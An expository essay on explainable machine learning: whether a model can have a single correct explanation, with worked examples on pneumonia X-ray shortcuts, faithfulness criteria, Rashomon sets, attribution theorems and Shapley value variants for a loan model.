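# Whether a machine-learning model can have one universal explanation, and how human experts choose among several

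## What it means to explain a model, and three senses of "universal"

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers, called parameters, a computer has set by working through examples. To build a model that reads chest X-rays, engineers give a training algorithm many thousands of scans labeled, for example, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The algorithm adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs match the labels well. The engineers then test the model on scans not used in training. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that it will do well on new patients.

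They do not learn from this how the model works. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a black box as a formula that is proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand, and they warn that such models often give the right answer for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found an example. Pneumonia was far more common in their scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) than in those from the US National Institutes of Health (1.2%). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled scans. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A pneumonia network trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two places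 but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. When the team changed the training data so that one hospital had ten times as much pneumonia as the other, scores at those two hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

So the network had been using the hospital as a clue, at least partly. Nobody could have found this by reading its 6,963,081 parameters. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar problem with COVID-19 classifiers, many of which were trained on data whose positive scans came from one source and negative scans from another.

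### Forms of explanation

An explanation of a model is an account of why the model gives its outputs, meant for a person to understand. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* offers two measures of success: how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and how consistently a person can predict the model's result. Neither measure specifies what form an explanation must take, and researchers have tried very different forms.

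*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. On a scan, the features are pixels or small patches, and colouring them by their numbers produces a heatmap, or saliency map. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who is told that the bank refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year and would have offered her one if she earned £45,000. A *rule* lists conditions under which the model gives a certain output. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, gives an example in which a credit model outputs "bad credit class" if the checking-account value is at most 0.16 and four further conditions on the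 loan amount, instalments, assets and savings hold.

An explanation by *similar past case* explains a prediction by showing earlier cases that resemble the new one. *Methods Overview*, another textbook chapter, describes an image classifier that finds the labelled images most similar to a new image and returns their most common class, so showing a person those images fully explains the prediction. A *stand-in model* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, such as a short decision tree that agrees with a bank's neural network about most applicants. A *circuit* is a part of a neural network that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as the components of a language model that together answer "Tokyo" to a question about Japan's capital.

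What is true of a stand-in model may not be true of the original. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica worked from an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider that inference a mistake, though they add that how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear.

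An explanation can be *local*, covering a single prediction, or *global*, covering how the model behaves across the data. The £45,000 counterfactual is local, while a ranking of features by their overall importance to the model is global. People easily move from local explanations to general claims. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, someone who sees an attribution highlight a hospital's watermark on a few scans will say that the model relies on the watermark, meaning on any scan that has one. A handful of local explanations is weak evidence for a claim that general.

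Most of these forms are usually *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a regression with a few coefficients. *Methods Overview* reserves the label "entirely interpretable" for the simplest of these, because a regression with hundreds of features can be read one coefficient at a time but hardly as a whole. Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explained black boxes, and that the supposed loss of accuracy is largely a myth. A readable model mostly removes the risk that an explanation will misdescribe it, though some audiences may still be unable to use what they read.

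### Faithful, plausible, acceptable

Suppose a hospital's pneumonia classifier relies on a label that technicians place in the corner of the image. The doctor who uses the classifier gets a heatmap with each result, and the heatmap highlights the lower lung, where she would look herself.

That explanation is *plausible* because it agrees with what she already believes about pneumonia. It is not *faithful*, because it does not describe what the model does. She may well find it *acceptable*, meaning good enough for her to use in the task at hand. A heatmap that highlights the corner label would be faithful but implausible. A busy doctor might dismiss it as a glitch, while a developer looking for defects would welcome it. Acceptability depends on the person and the task, and neither faithfulness nor plausibility guarantees it.

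*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also treats plausibility as relative to the user's knowledge and biases, and holds that neither plausibility nor faithfulness implies the other. A mismatch between the two can cause harm. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

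Faithfulness also needs a stated test. Nobody can observe a network's decision process directly in a form that a person can follow, so researchers fall back on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different verdicts. One proxy for images is to cover up patches and check whether the model's score moves most where the heatmap is brightest. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared this test with the more usual one of overlap with boxes that radiologists have drawn. Multiplying the classifier's own heatmap by a map from a separate network, one that had never seen a disease label, improved the overlap in an exploratory analysis. The combined map was also the least faithful of the three that Qiu tested. It had become a better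 pointer to the disease and a worse account of the classifier. (The gain itself is tentative, since Qiu chose the design on the same boxes that scored it.)

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known defects to test whether a user could notice an unfaithful explanation or a hidden shortcut. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children below puberty in the training set, trained a model, and counted it as reliant on the tag only if adding the tag to other patients' scans moved more than 85% of them into the below-puberty class. Attribution methods could expose the tag to someone who already suspected it and fed in scans that carried it, but none conclusively revealed the problem from scans without the tag. The team then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier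 with similar planted defects. Participants who had no warning did not detect the defects with any of the explanations. Among those who were warned, only a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance helped, and only when the defect was visible. This study used dog breeds rather than medical scans, but a shortcut that nobody suspects is presumably no easier to spot in a hospital.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest, for two networks and 303,768 decisions each. At the training hospital, this measure separated right from wrong positive findings with an AUC of 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, which is close to chance. The networks' confidence scored 0.646 and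 0.660. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the measure was somewhat informative for one network (0.618), but still less so than that network's confidence. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure of plausibility, and a radiologist's judgement of each map might do better.

### Three claims under one word

People who call an explanation or method "universal" may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

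The *one-method claim* is that a single method of explanation is best for every model and every question. Rudin and colleagues give a reason to doubt it: interpretability, like accuracy, can be measured in many ways, and the right measure depends on the domain. A model that works from a table of patient records is easier to understand if it uses only a few of the columns, but a model that classifies photographs would be no easier to understand if it used only a few pixels.

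The *one-truth claim* is that each behaviour of a model has exactly one correct explanation, whoever is asking. Counterfactuals seem to challenge this claim because, as Wachter and colleagues stress, several can be true of the same decision. A rejected applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, and perhaps also by asking for a smaller amount. A defender of the claim can reply that these counterfactuals are parts of one complete explanation.

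The *every-audience claim* is that one explanation serves all *stakeholders*, meaning everyone with a reason to ask for one, from the developer to the person the decision affects.

The one-truth claim could be true even if the every-audience claim is false. Suppose the complete and only correct account of the pneumonia classifier is a circuit with thousands of components, some of which detect the corner label and raise the score. This account is equally true for the patient and the developer, but only the developer can use it. The patient needs a sentence saying that the score came from the hospital's label, so a radiologist should look at the scan again. If that sentence and the circuit count as the same explanation at two lengths, the every-audience claim survives, but it then requires only that everybody be told something true. Hardly anyone disputes that requirement, and the disagreement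 that remains is about which truths to give to whom.

The one-truth claim does not imply the one-method claim either. Every behaviour could have a single correct account even if no single tool could recover that account from every kind of model.

### A refused loan

A much smaller model than the X-ray network raises the same issues. A bank's model receives each applicant's income and savings but approves or refuses loans on income alone. In the bank's data, applicants with higher incomes always have more savings too. The model refuses a loan to an applicant whose income and savings are both low.

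A rejected loan applicant wants to know what she could change to get a loan next time, and in particular whether saving more would help. An auditor wants to know whether the decisions depend on income or savings, and whether the bank is allowed to use that information that way. The developer worries about how the model will treat future applicants, such as a pensioner with a small income and large savings, a combination that never appeared in the data.

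All three would ask, "Why did the model refuse her?" The whole model fits in one line, so if a single answer doesn't satisfy them all, complexity isn't the reason. Even for a model this simple, attribution methods can disagree about how much savings contributed to the refusal.

Wachter and colleagues list three ways an explanation can help the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result. They argue that none of these requires revealing the model's internal logic. An auditor or a developer might well insist on seeing that logic.

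### Many good models

The bank could easily have ended up with a different model. Savings follow income so closely in its records that a model using savings alone, with a matching cut-off, would make the same decision about every past applicant. The data give no reason to prefer either model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Japanese film in which four incompatible accounts of a murder each explain the events. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes him as saying that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

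The *Rashomon set* makes this exact. It contains every model whose error is within a stated margin of the best one found. Write L(f) for the loss of a model f, a number that measures its error on the data; F for the family of models under consideration; and f\* for the best model found in that family. For a margin ε of zero or more,

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1 to 3% drop in accuracy as a typical margin. Because listing every model in the set is often impractical, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses an empirical version. This version is built by training the same architecture many times under different random conditions and keeping the models whose loss is within ε of the best in that pool. If the bank's income model is the best available,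 the savings model belongs to the set even at a margin of zero, because the two tie.

Models in the set can differ a great deal. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions that they can differ in which variables matter and in what they predict for individual people. *ElliCE* (2026) adds that they may suggest different ways to change an outcome. For example, the refused applicant would need to earn more under one of the bank's two candidate models and to save more under the other.

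Having many good models is different from having many correct explanations of one model. The income model refused this applicant, so the savings model that the bank never built does not help explain the refusal. The Rashomon set matters to people who want to learn from the model what makes a good borrower, and to people who are still choosing which model to use.

Philosophers have argued over these claims, and mathematicians have proved limits on what any single explanation can do. Computational experiments measure how much explanation methods agree. Other researchers have surveyed stakeholders about what they need, studied which explanations experts accept, and run controlled experiments on whether explanations improve experts' decisions. Some working systems have a *human in the loop*, where a *domain expert* (someone skilled in the subject, such as a physician or a loan officer, who need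 not know machine learning) changes the explanation or the model itself.

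## Philosophical arguments for and against a single correct explanation

Whether a model's decision can have one correct explanation depends partly on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) starts by defining an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that ...?", a working definition that most of these philosophers could accept. For example, we can explain why a window shattered by saying that somebody threw a rock at it. Philosophers disagree about whether the correct answer depends partly on who is asking.

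### Correct answers and good answers

The first modern theory of explanation leaves that person out. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological model, in which an explanation is a valid argument that derives an event from a general law and particular facts. The validity of such an argument does not depend on who reads it. The bank example from the previous section fits this pattern if the rule used by the bank's model can stand in for a law of nature. The bank's model refuses everyone whose income is below the cut-off, and this applicant's income is below the cut-off, so the model refused her.

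The deductive model of explanation allows irrelevant facts into an explanation, because an argument can include them and still be valid. Suppose a machine-learning model refuses every applicant with a low income and ignores savings. It then refuses everyone whose income and savings are both low, so a valid argument can cite an applicant's low savings even though they had no effect on her refusal. Sovrano and Vitali (2021) report in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* that philosophers came to regard the deductive model as fatally flawed. Wesley Salmon's causal account instead takes an explanation to describe the chain of causes and effects behind the event, which excludes her savings.

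Both theories are *non-pragmatic*, meaning that neither mentions an audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question, from *pragmatic* theories, on which it is a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. Suppose a kindergartner asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome, and the researcher hands him a paper on chromosome 21. A non-pragmatic theorist would say the boy has the explanation but doesn't understand it, while a pragmatic theorist would say he hasn't yet been given a good one.

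Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) is the usual starting point for pragmatic theories. He held that a why-question contains a contrast, often unspoken. Räz illustrates this with "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress falls on Adam, a suitable answer is that nobody else was there. If it falls on the apple, a suitable answer is that there was pie but Adam is watching his diet. Both answers may be true, but neither answers the other question. According to Sovrano and Vitali, van Fraassen also held that the answer depends on background assumptions, because it should let the asker work out how probable the event was, given what she already accepts.

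Peter Achinstein went further than van Fraassen. He treated explaining as an act in which a person answers a question, not necessarily a why-question, in order to make somebody understand. One can accept van Fraassen's point about contrast without accepting this. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than her neighbour, the correct answer might still be the same for anyone who asked that question.

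### One explanation or many

*Monism* about explanation is the view that each phenomenon has only one true explanation, and *pluralism* is the view that it can have several. Kim observes that non-pragmatic theories are typically, but not always, monist, and that pragmatic theories fit naturally with pluralism.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, list five possible reasons why a car is red: it reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, someone painted it red, no one painted it blue, red is the owner's favourite colour, or the dealer had no other colours in stock. They conclude that which reason counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and why. But several of these reasons could be true at once, and someone who thinks explanation doesn't depend on the listener could accept every true one as an explanation.

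The philosopher Robert Nozick, Besold and Uckelman's main target, is committed to something like the view that a fact can have more than one correct explanation. He treated "correctly explains" as a relation between truths that doesn't depend on an audience, and he held that it is transitive: if the owner's taste explains the paint job and the paint job explains the colour, then the owner's taste explains the colour too. The colour therefore has at least two correct explanations. A monist has to reply that these are parts of one complete explanation.

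Räz is a cautious pluralist. He notes that after decades of work there is still no generally accepted theory of scientific explanation. But he denies that this alone makes explanations of machine learning equally varied, since machine learning is only part of science. He hopes for a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, though nobody has yet drawn up these sets.

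### The stakeholder argument

Researchers who work on explaining AI have mostly reached pluralism in a different way, by considering who is asking for the explanation.

1. An explanation of a model answers a question that someone has about it.
2. Different stakeholders ask different questions.
3. What an answer conveys to a person depends on what she already knows.
4. Therefore no single answer serves every stakeholder.

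The standard reference for the claim that stakeholders ask different questions is *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes four communities. Developers want explanations for testing and debugging, and theorists want to understand how deep networks work in general. "Ethicists", who here include lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users want to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having done so. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists mostly ask whether the system was built correctly, while users and ethicists mostly ask whether it is the right system. They admit that this risks overgeneralising, and they base it on their knowledge of the field rather than on a survey.

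People can also ask different questions in nearly the same words. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not creditworthy?" A model can predict well from proxies that have no causal influence on loan repayment. An explanation that names such a proxy is a correct answer to the first question, but a customer who takes it as an answer to the second will be misled and may waste effort changing something that makes her no more likely to repay.

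*Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (Michael, 2021) contrasts universal with contextual explanation and claims that the right explanation depends on what the listener already knows. When an operating system advises a restart, an ordinary user needs to hear only that an application has malfunctioned, while the system's developer needs to know which program failed and that it had more than 40 documents open. Even people with equal knowledge would not all want the same explanation. If a machine advises someone not to drink milk, "it is a dairy product" is the better reason for a vegan and "it contains lactose" is the better reason for someone who is lactose-intolerant, though either person would understand both.

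Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability relative to an audience. They describe it as reasoning applied to transparent insights about a system, interpreted using background knowledge in a specific context, to produce understanding in a selected group of people. They also regard explaining as an interactive process. Someone who knows only that a switch turns on a bulb can operate the light, but someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats a filament can apply that knowledge to other circuits. Sokol and Flach argue that even being a "black box" is a matter of degree and depends on the observer.

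The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because different questions can have the same answer. From the bank's one-line rule, the applicant can work out that saving more won't help, the auditor can see that savings don't affect the decision, and the developer can see that the bank will refuse the pensioner with large savings. Räz makes the more general point that a full description of how a model turns inputs into outputs entails the answer to every what-if question about it, so anyone who could grasp that description wouldn't need separate counterfactuals.

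The argument therefore also depends on the premise that no answer that covers everyone's questions is simple enough for everyone to understand. This is false for the bank's rule but very likely true for the X-ray network with nearly seven million parameters, at least with any description available now.

### One account, many presentations

Someone who believes in a single correct explanation can accept all of this and still object that there is one complete and true account of what the model does, and that engineers and patients only see different presentations of it.

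Preece and colleagues come close to this position themselves, since they describe the communities' concerns as broadly compatible. They propose a composite "explanation object" from which software could extract what each recipient needs. In their example, a wildlife monitoring system classifies an image as a gorilla, and the explanation has three layers. The bottom layer, mainly for developers and theorists, holds a saliency map tied to the model's internal states. The middle layer adds labels showing that the highlighted features are gorilla features. The top layer holds further examples showing that the system does not classify pictures of humans as gorillas. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, likewise distinguishes between the evidence an analyst extracts from a model and the account a recipient gets, and asks for a record linking each claim to its source.

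One reply is that the complete account may just be the model itself. Räz considers an explanation that cites a model's entire history: its parameters, its training process, its training data and where all of these came from. Nobody could take it in, so in his view it is not an explanation. A similar problem arose with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which ran on symbolic rules. Their makers could print a trace of the reasoning behind any output. According to Preece and colleagues, these traces were often too complex for developers to interpret easily and largely unintelligible to end-users, because human experts did not recognise the way the system reasoned.

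A strict non-pragmatic theorist need not accept this. On their view, if the chromosome paper explains Down's syndrome to a child who can't read it, then seven million parameters can explain a diagnosis to a patient who can't follow them. But a universal explanation in that sense helps no one, and it doesn't support the claim that one explanation *serves* every audience.

The better reply, I would have to say on the pluralists' behalf, concerns selection.

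Someone has to decide which parts of the complete account to pass on, and the account itself provides no basis for choosing. Suppose a refused applicant asks for the smallest change that would have got her the loan. Räz points out that "smallest" needs a measure of distance between applications. The complete account covers both £5,000 more income and two more years in the same job, but it doesn't establish which change is smaller. To rank them, the bank has to consider what the applicant wants the answer for, and perhaps what she could realistically do.

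Choosing among explanations also carries a danger for pluralists. Asking which inputs to change takes the model for granted, and Räz warns that a contrast can exclude what needs explaining, such as why the bank used this model when a readable one might have worked as well. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. It deliberately leaves out that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Everything the bank tells her may be true, but choosing among true answers requires a purpose, and the bank's purpose may conflict with the applicant's.

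Shortening an explanation for lay readers raises a similar difficulty. Räz considers giving them a sketch of the expert's explanation. The sketch can mislead them if the expert doesn't tell them where it differs from the full explanation, but telling them may bring back the overload that the sketch was meant to prevent. He suggests that an expert could guide each person through the differences according to that person's goals, though this takes much more work than giving everyone the same sketch.

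The objection is still partly right, because an explanation's purpose can determine which answer to give but not whether that answer is true. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. That explanation is false whether it is given to the applicant, the auditor or the developer. The answers must also be consistent with each other, since they all concern one model. If the bank tells the applicant that saving more would have helped, and tells the auditor that savings play no part, one of those statements is false.

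### Soothing falsehoods

Another problem for pragmatic theories is that if an explanation is whatever satisfies the listener, a comforting lie can be an excellent explanation. Kim asks why an AI's makers should not offer oncologists a "hypnotizing explanation" if the only goal were to make them trust its diagnoses. Philip Kitcher and Salmon raised a related objection to van Fraassen in 1987. As Räz presents it, van Fraassen's theory lets context determine too much, including which kinds of facts may support an answer.

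Kim still judges an explanation by its audience but adds conditions. An explanation is good to the extent that it is reasonably accurate about the AI's internal workings and the listener can correctly answer, without lucky guesses, relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He imagines that an automated mortgage system has rejected a Black applicant. The bank submits ten equally qualified fake applications, and the system accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from Black applicants. The bank then finds that the system has linked African American names to poor postcodes and lower repayment. An applicant who understands this explanation should be able to say with confidence that a whiter-sounding name would have improved his chances.

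The what-if questions can expose some false explanations even without the demand for accuracy. Suppose the first bank tells its applicant that her savings were too low. She will then predict that more savings on the same income would get her the loan, but the model would still reject her. If the bank asks her only about applicants like those in its records, whose savings rise with their incomes, she will get every answer right. The demand for accuracy is needed to rule out a false explanation that passes such an easy test.

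It is less clear how accurate an explanation must be. Kim allows a kindergartner to learn evolution from a picture of humans descending from apes, though he regards the picture as strictly incorrect. Besold and Uckelman require a practical explanation only to approximate the truth. Sovrano and Vitali treat explaining as separate from truth, and note that science has produced high-quality explanations that turned out to be false. When they call something an explanation, they do not imply that anyone should believe it.

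Räz describes two conflicting threats to the objectivity of explanations. The first is dependence on the individual: if an explanation has to be graspable, and people grasp different things, then each person may seem to decide what counts as an explanation. Räz answers that in science a community of trained people decides what can be grasped. Its members can disagree or be wrong, but no single listener's satisfaction decides what counts. The second threat is lack of *factivity*, meaning that the explanation departs from the facts. Making a large model graspable usually takes idealisation, a deliberate distortion that loses some accuracy. Räz accepts that neither threat can be avoided entirely. He wants people at least to label idealisations as such, and adds that later work often drops the labels.

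### What "accurate" leaves open

The answer to the hypnotist is that an explanation must also be accurate about the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims.

Two of the criteria they examine show why. Let s(x) be the model's score for its decision on input x, and let R be the set of features that an explanation names. Then

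sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the features it names should be enough to support the decision, and high comprehensiveness, because the decision should weaken without them.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. A refusal scores 1, an approval scores 0, and any removed feature is replaced with an acceptable value. The bank explains that her income was too low. With only the low income kept, the model still refuses her, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible result. With the low income removed, the model still refuses her because of the missed payment, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result here. The two criteria therefore disagree about the same explanation. Shanklin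 and colleagues prove the stronger result that these two criteria, and a third that checks whether attribution numbers predict changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Neither test is wrong in this example, because "Your income was too low" can mean that her income alone was enough to get her refused, which is true, or that she would have got the loan with a higher income, which is false. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in a common form and find that they differ in which altered inputs are compared, which model responses count as favourable, and how the results are combined. These choices determine what the explanation means and how widely it has to hold. Once they are made, there is a definite answer to whether the explanation is faithful.

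Shanklin and colleagues draw their main case from American credit law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that takes the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and divides it among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of her available credit, which together add 4 to her risk score but add nothing separately. A record of late payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payment and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high use of credit would take 4 off the score, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender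 had misreported her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Splitting the effect makes sense if the notice is meant to apportion responsibility without counting anything twice, but less so if it is meant to help applicants find errors. The notice's purpose doesn't always settle the choice, however. When either of two faults is enough for a penalty, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so a rule that ranks reasons by their individual effects would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat such interactions.

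This makes the objectivity reply more exact without weakening it much. Only a claim about features, not a bare list of them, can be true or false, and the model's behaviour determines which it is. An explanation like the hypnotist's, which names only "employment stability" when the model ignores it, still fails both tests above. But the reply can no longer treat accuracy as a neutral filter, applied before anyone asks what the explanation is for. A lender allowed to choose its criterion after seeing the results could pick whichever one its notices pass, which is a good reason to make it state and defend the criterion in advance.

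Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria share a single standard of accuracy, the model's behaviour, but this is partly because their common form admits only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's scores. They acknowledge that someone could hold a rival conception, on which a faithful explanation has to match the model's internal computation, and researchers who look for circuits may well hold it. Two explanations could then fit the model's behaviour equally well while only one of them described how the model produced it.

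## Mathematical limits on a single best explanation

Shanklin and colleagues found that tests of faithfulness differ partly in which altered inputs they compare. Explanation methods differ in the same way, and computer scientists have used this difference to prove that no single method suits every question.

### Eight methods, one recipe

A feature attribution can look like a direct reading of a model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular attribution methods work by fitting a stand-in model instead. Each method chooses the simple model g that best matches the original model f on altered versions of the input. The distribution of altered inputs is the method's *neighbourhood*. For an input x₀, the chosen model is

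g\* = the g in G with the lowest average loss ℓ(f, g) over the neighbourhood Z of x₀,

where G is the family of simple models and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between g and f. All eight methods take G to be the linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The weights are the explanation.

| Method | How it alters the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
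| C-LIME | Adds random noise to the features | Outputs of f |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to the features | Slopes of f |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards nothing | Slopes of f |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes of f |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input by a factor just below 1 | Slopes of f |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Sets some features to zero | Outputs of f, or changes in them |

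The last three methods differ in how often they try each combination of features. Some well-known methods do not fit the recipe, including Grad-CAM, a common way of making heatmaps.

The function f(x) = x² shows how much the neighbourhood matters. At x = 1, the gradient is the slope at that point, 2x = 2. Integrated gradients instead looks at the whole journey from 0 to 1, during which the slope rises from 0 to 2. The single number that best matches all those slopes is their average:

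∫₀¹ 2x dx = 1.

So one method gives 2 and the other gives 1. (Integrated gradients also multiplies the average slope by the distance travelled, but here that distance is 1.) Neither number is a mistake. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21. A slope of 2 predicts a rise of 0.2, while a slope of 1 predicts only 0.1. If x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. A slope of 1 predicts this exactly, while a slope of 2 predicts twice as much. A slope of 1 is the best a straight line can do over that range, but halfway along it still predicts 0.5 when the true output is 0.25.

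Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. They measure how far the model is from the simple family by

d(f, G) = the smallest, over all g in G, of the largest loss that g has on any input.

Even the best simple model has a loss of at least d(f, G) on some input. The theorem is that however well an explanation g\* fits its own neighbourhood, its loss is at least d(f, G) on some input in another neighbourhood.

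The proof uses a new neighbourhood along the straight line from x₀ to the input where the explanation g\* has its largest loss. The largest loss of g\* on this neighbourhood is therefore its largest loss anywhere, which is at least d(f, G) because g\* belongs to G.

Take x² between 0 and 2, with loss measured as the gap between the two outputs. The best straight line is 2x − 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at 0, 1 and 2, so d is 0.5. The tangent at x = 1, 2x − 1, is almost exact near x = 1 but off by 1 at both ends.

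The exception is a model f that already belongs to the simple family G, because d(f, G) is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case to screen methods by checking whether each can recover a linear model. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the gradient returns the weight, 3, but integrated gradients returns the weight times the input, 6. They therefore recommend gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for on-or-off features. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete features, such as a count of missed payments.

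The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood of inputs, which may be one nobody cares about. An applicant who wants to know about a small rise in income is unaffected if her explanation fails for millionaires. But the theorem does show that, for a complicated model, "no universal 'best' explanation exists", as Han and colleagues put it, until somebody specifies the neighbourhood.

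The same choice largely determines which explanation method does best in a comparison. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network for life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When they replaced the features with zero, the five methods that scale features or set them to zero did best. When they added random noise instead, gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

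### Two Shapley values for one refusal

With income recorded as 0 or 1, the bank's income model is linear, so the no-free-lunch theorem places no limit on explaining it. Yet two versions of the same attribution method give different explanations of why the model refused an applicant.

The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applying them to a model requires defining what its output would be if only some of the features were known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this definition the value function and describe two common versions. The *interventional* version fixes the known features and fills in the others from randomly chosen records, which breaks any link between the two groups. The *conditional* version averages only over records that match the known features, which keeps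 the link.

Suppose income and savings are each 0 (low) or 1 (high) with equal probability and, as before, always match in the records. The model is f = income, where an output of 1 means approval, and the refused applicant has 0 for both. The average output is 0.5, so her Shapley values must sum to her output minus the average, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

| Known features | Average output, link broken (interventional) | Average output, link kept (conditional) |
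|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The versions differ only when savings are known and income is not. One version breaks the link between savings and income by taking the missing income from a random record, and half of those incomes are 1. The other keeps the link by using only applicants with low savings, who all have low incomes.

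A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. With two features, there are two orders.

With the link broken:

- Income first: income contributes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, then savings contribute 0 − 0 = 0.
- Savings first: savings contribute 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, then income contributes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.
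- Average: income −0.5, savings 0.

With the link kept:

- Income first: income contributes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, then savings contribute 0 − 0 = 0.
- Savings first: savings contribute 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, then income contributes 0 − 0 = 0.
- Average: income −0.25, savings −0.25.

Both pairs of numbers add up to −0.5, and both are correct. The interventional values show which features the model's output depends on. The conditional values measure how much learning each feature tells us about the decision. A loan broker who knows only that a client has low savings can predict a refusal with certainty, so savings are informative to the broker.

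The refused applicant is likely to take the −0.25 for savings as advice to save more. But if she raises her savings to 1 and her income stays at 0, the model will still output 0 and refuse her again. The conditional values would also mislead an auditor, because the rival savings model agrees with this one on every record and so would get the same −0.25 for both features. The interventional values differ between the models, since the savings model gets 0 for income and −0.5 for savings.

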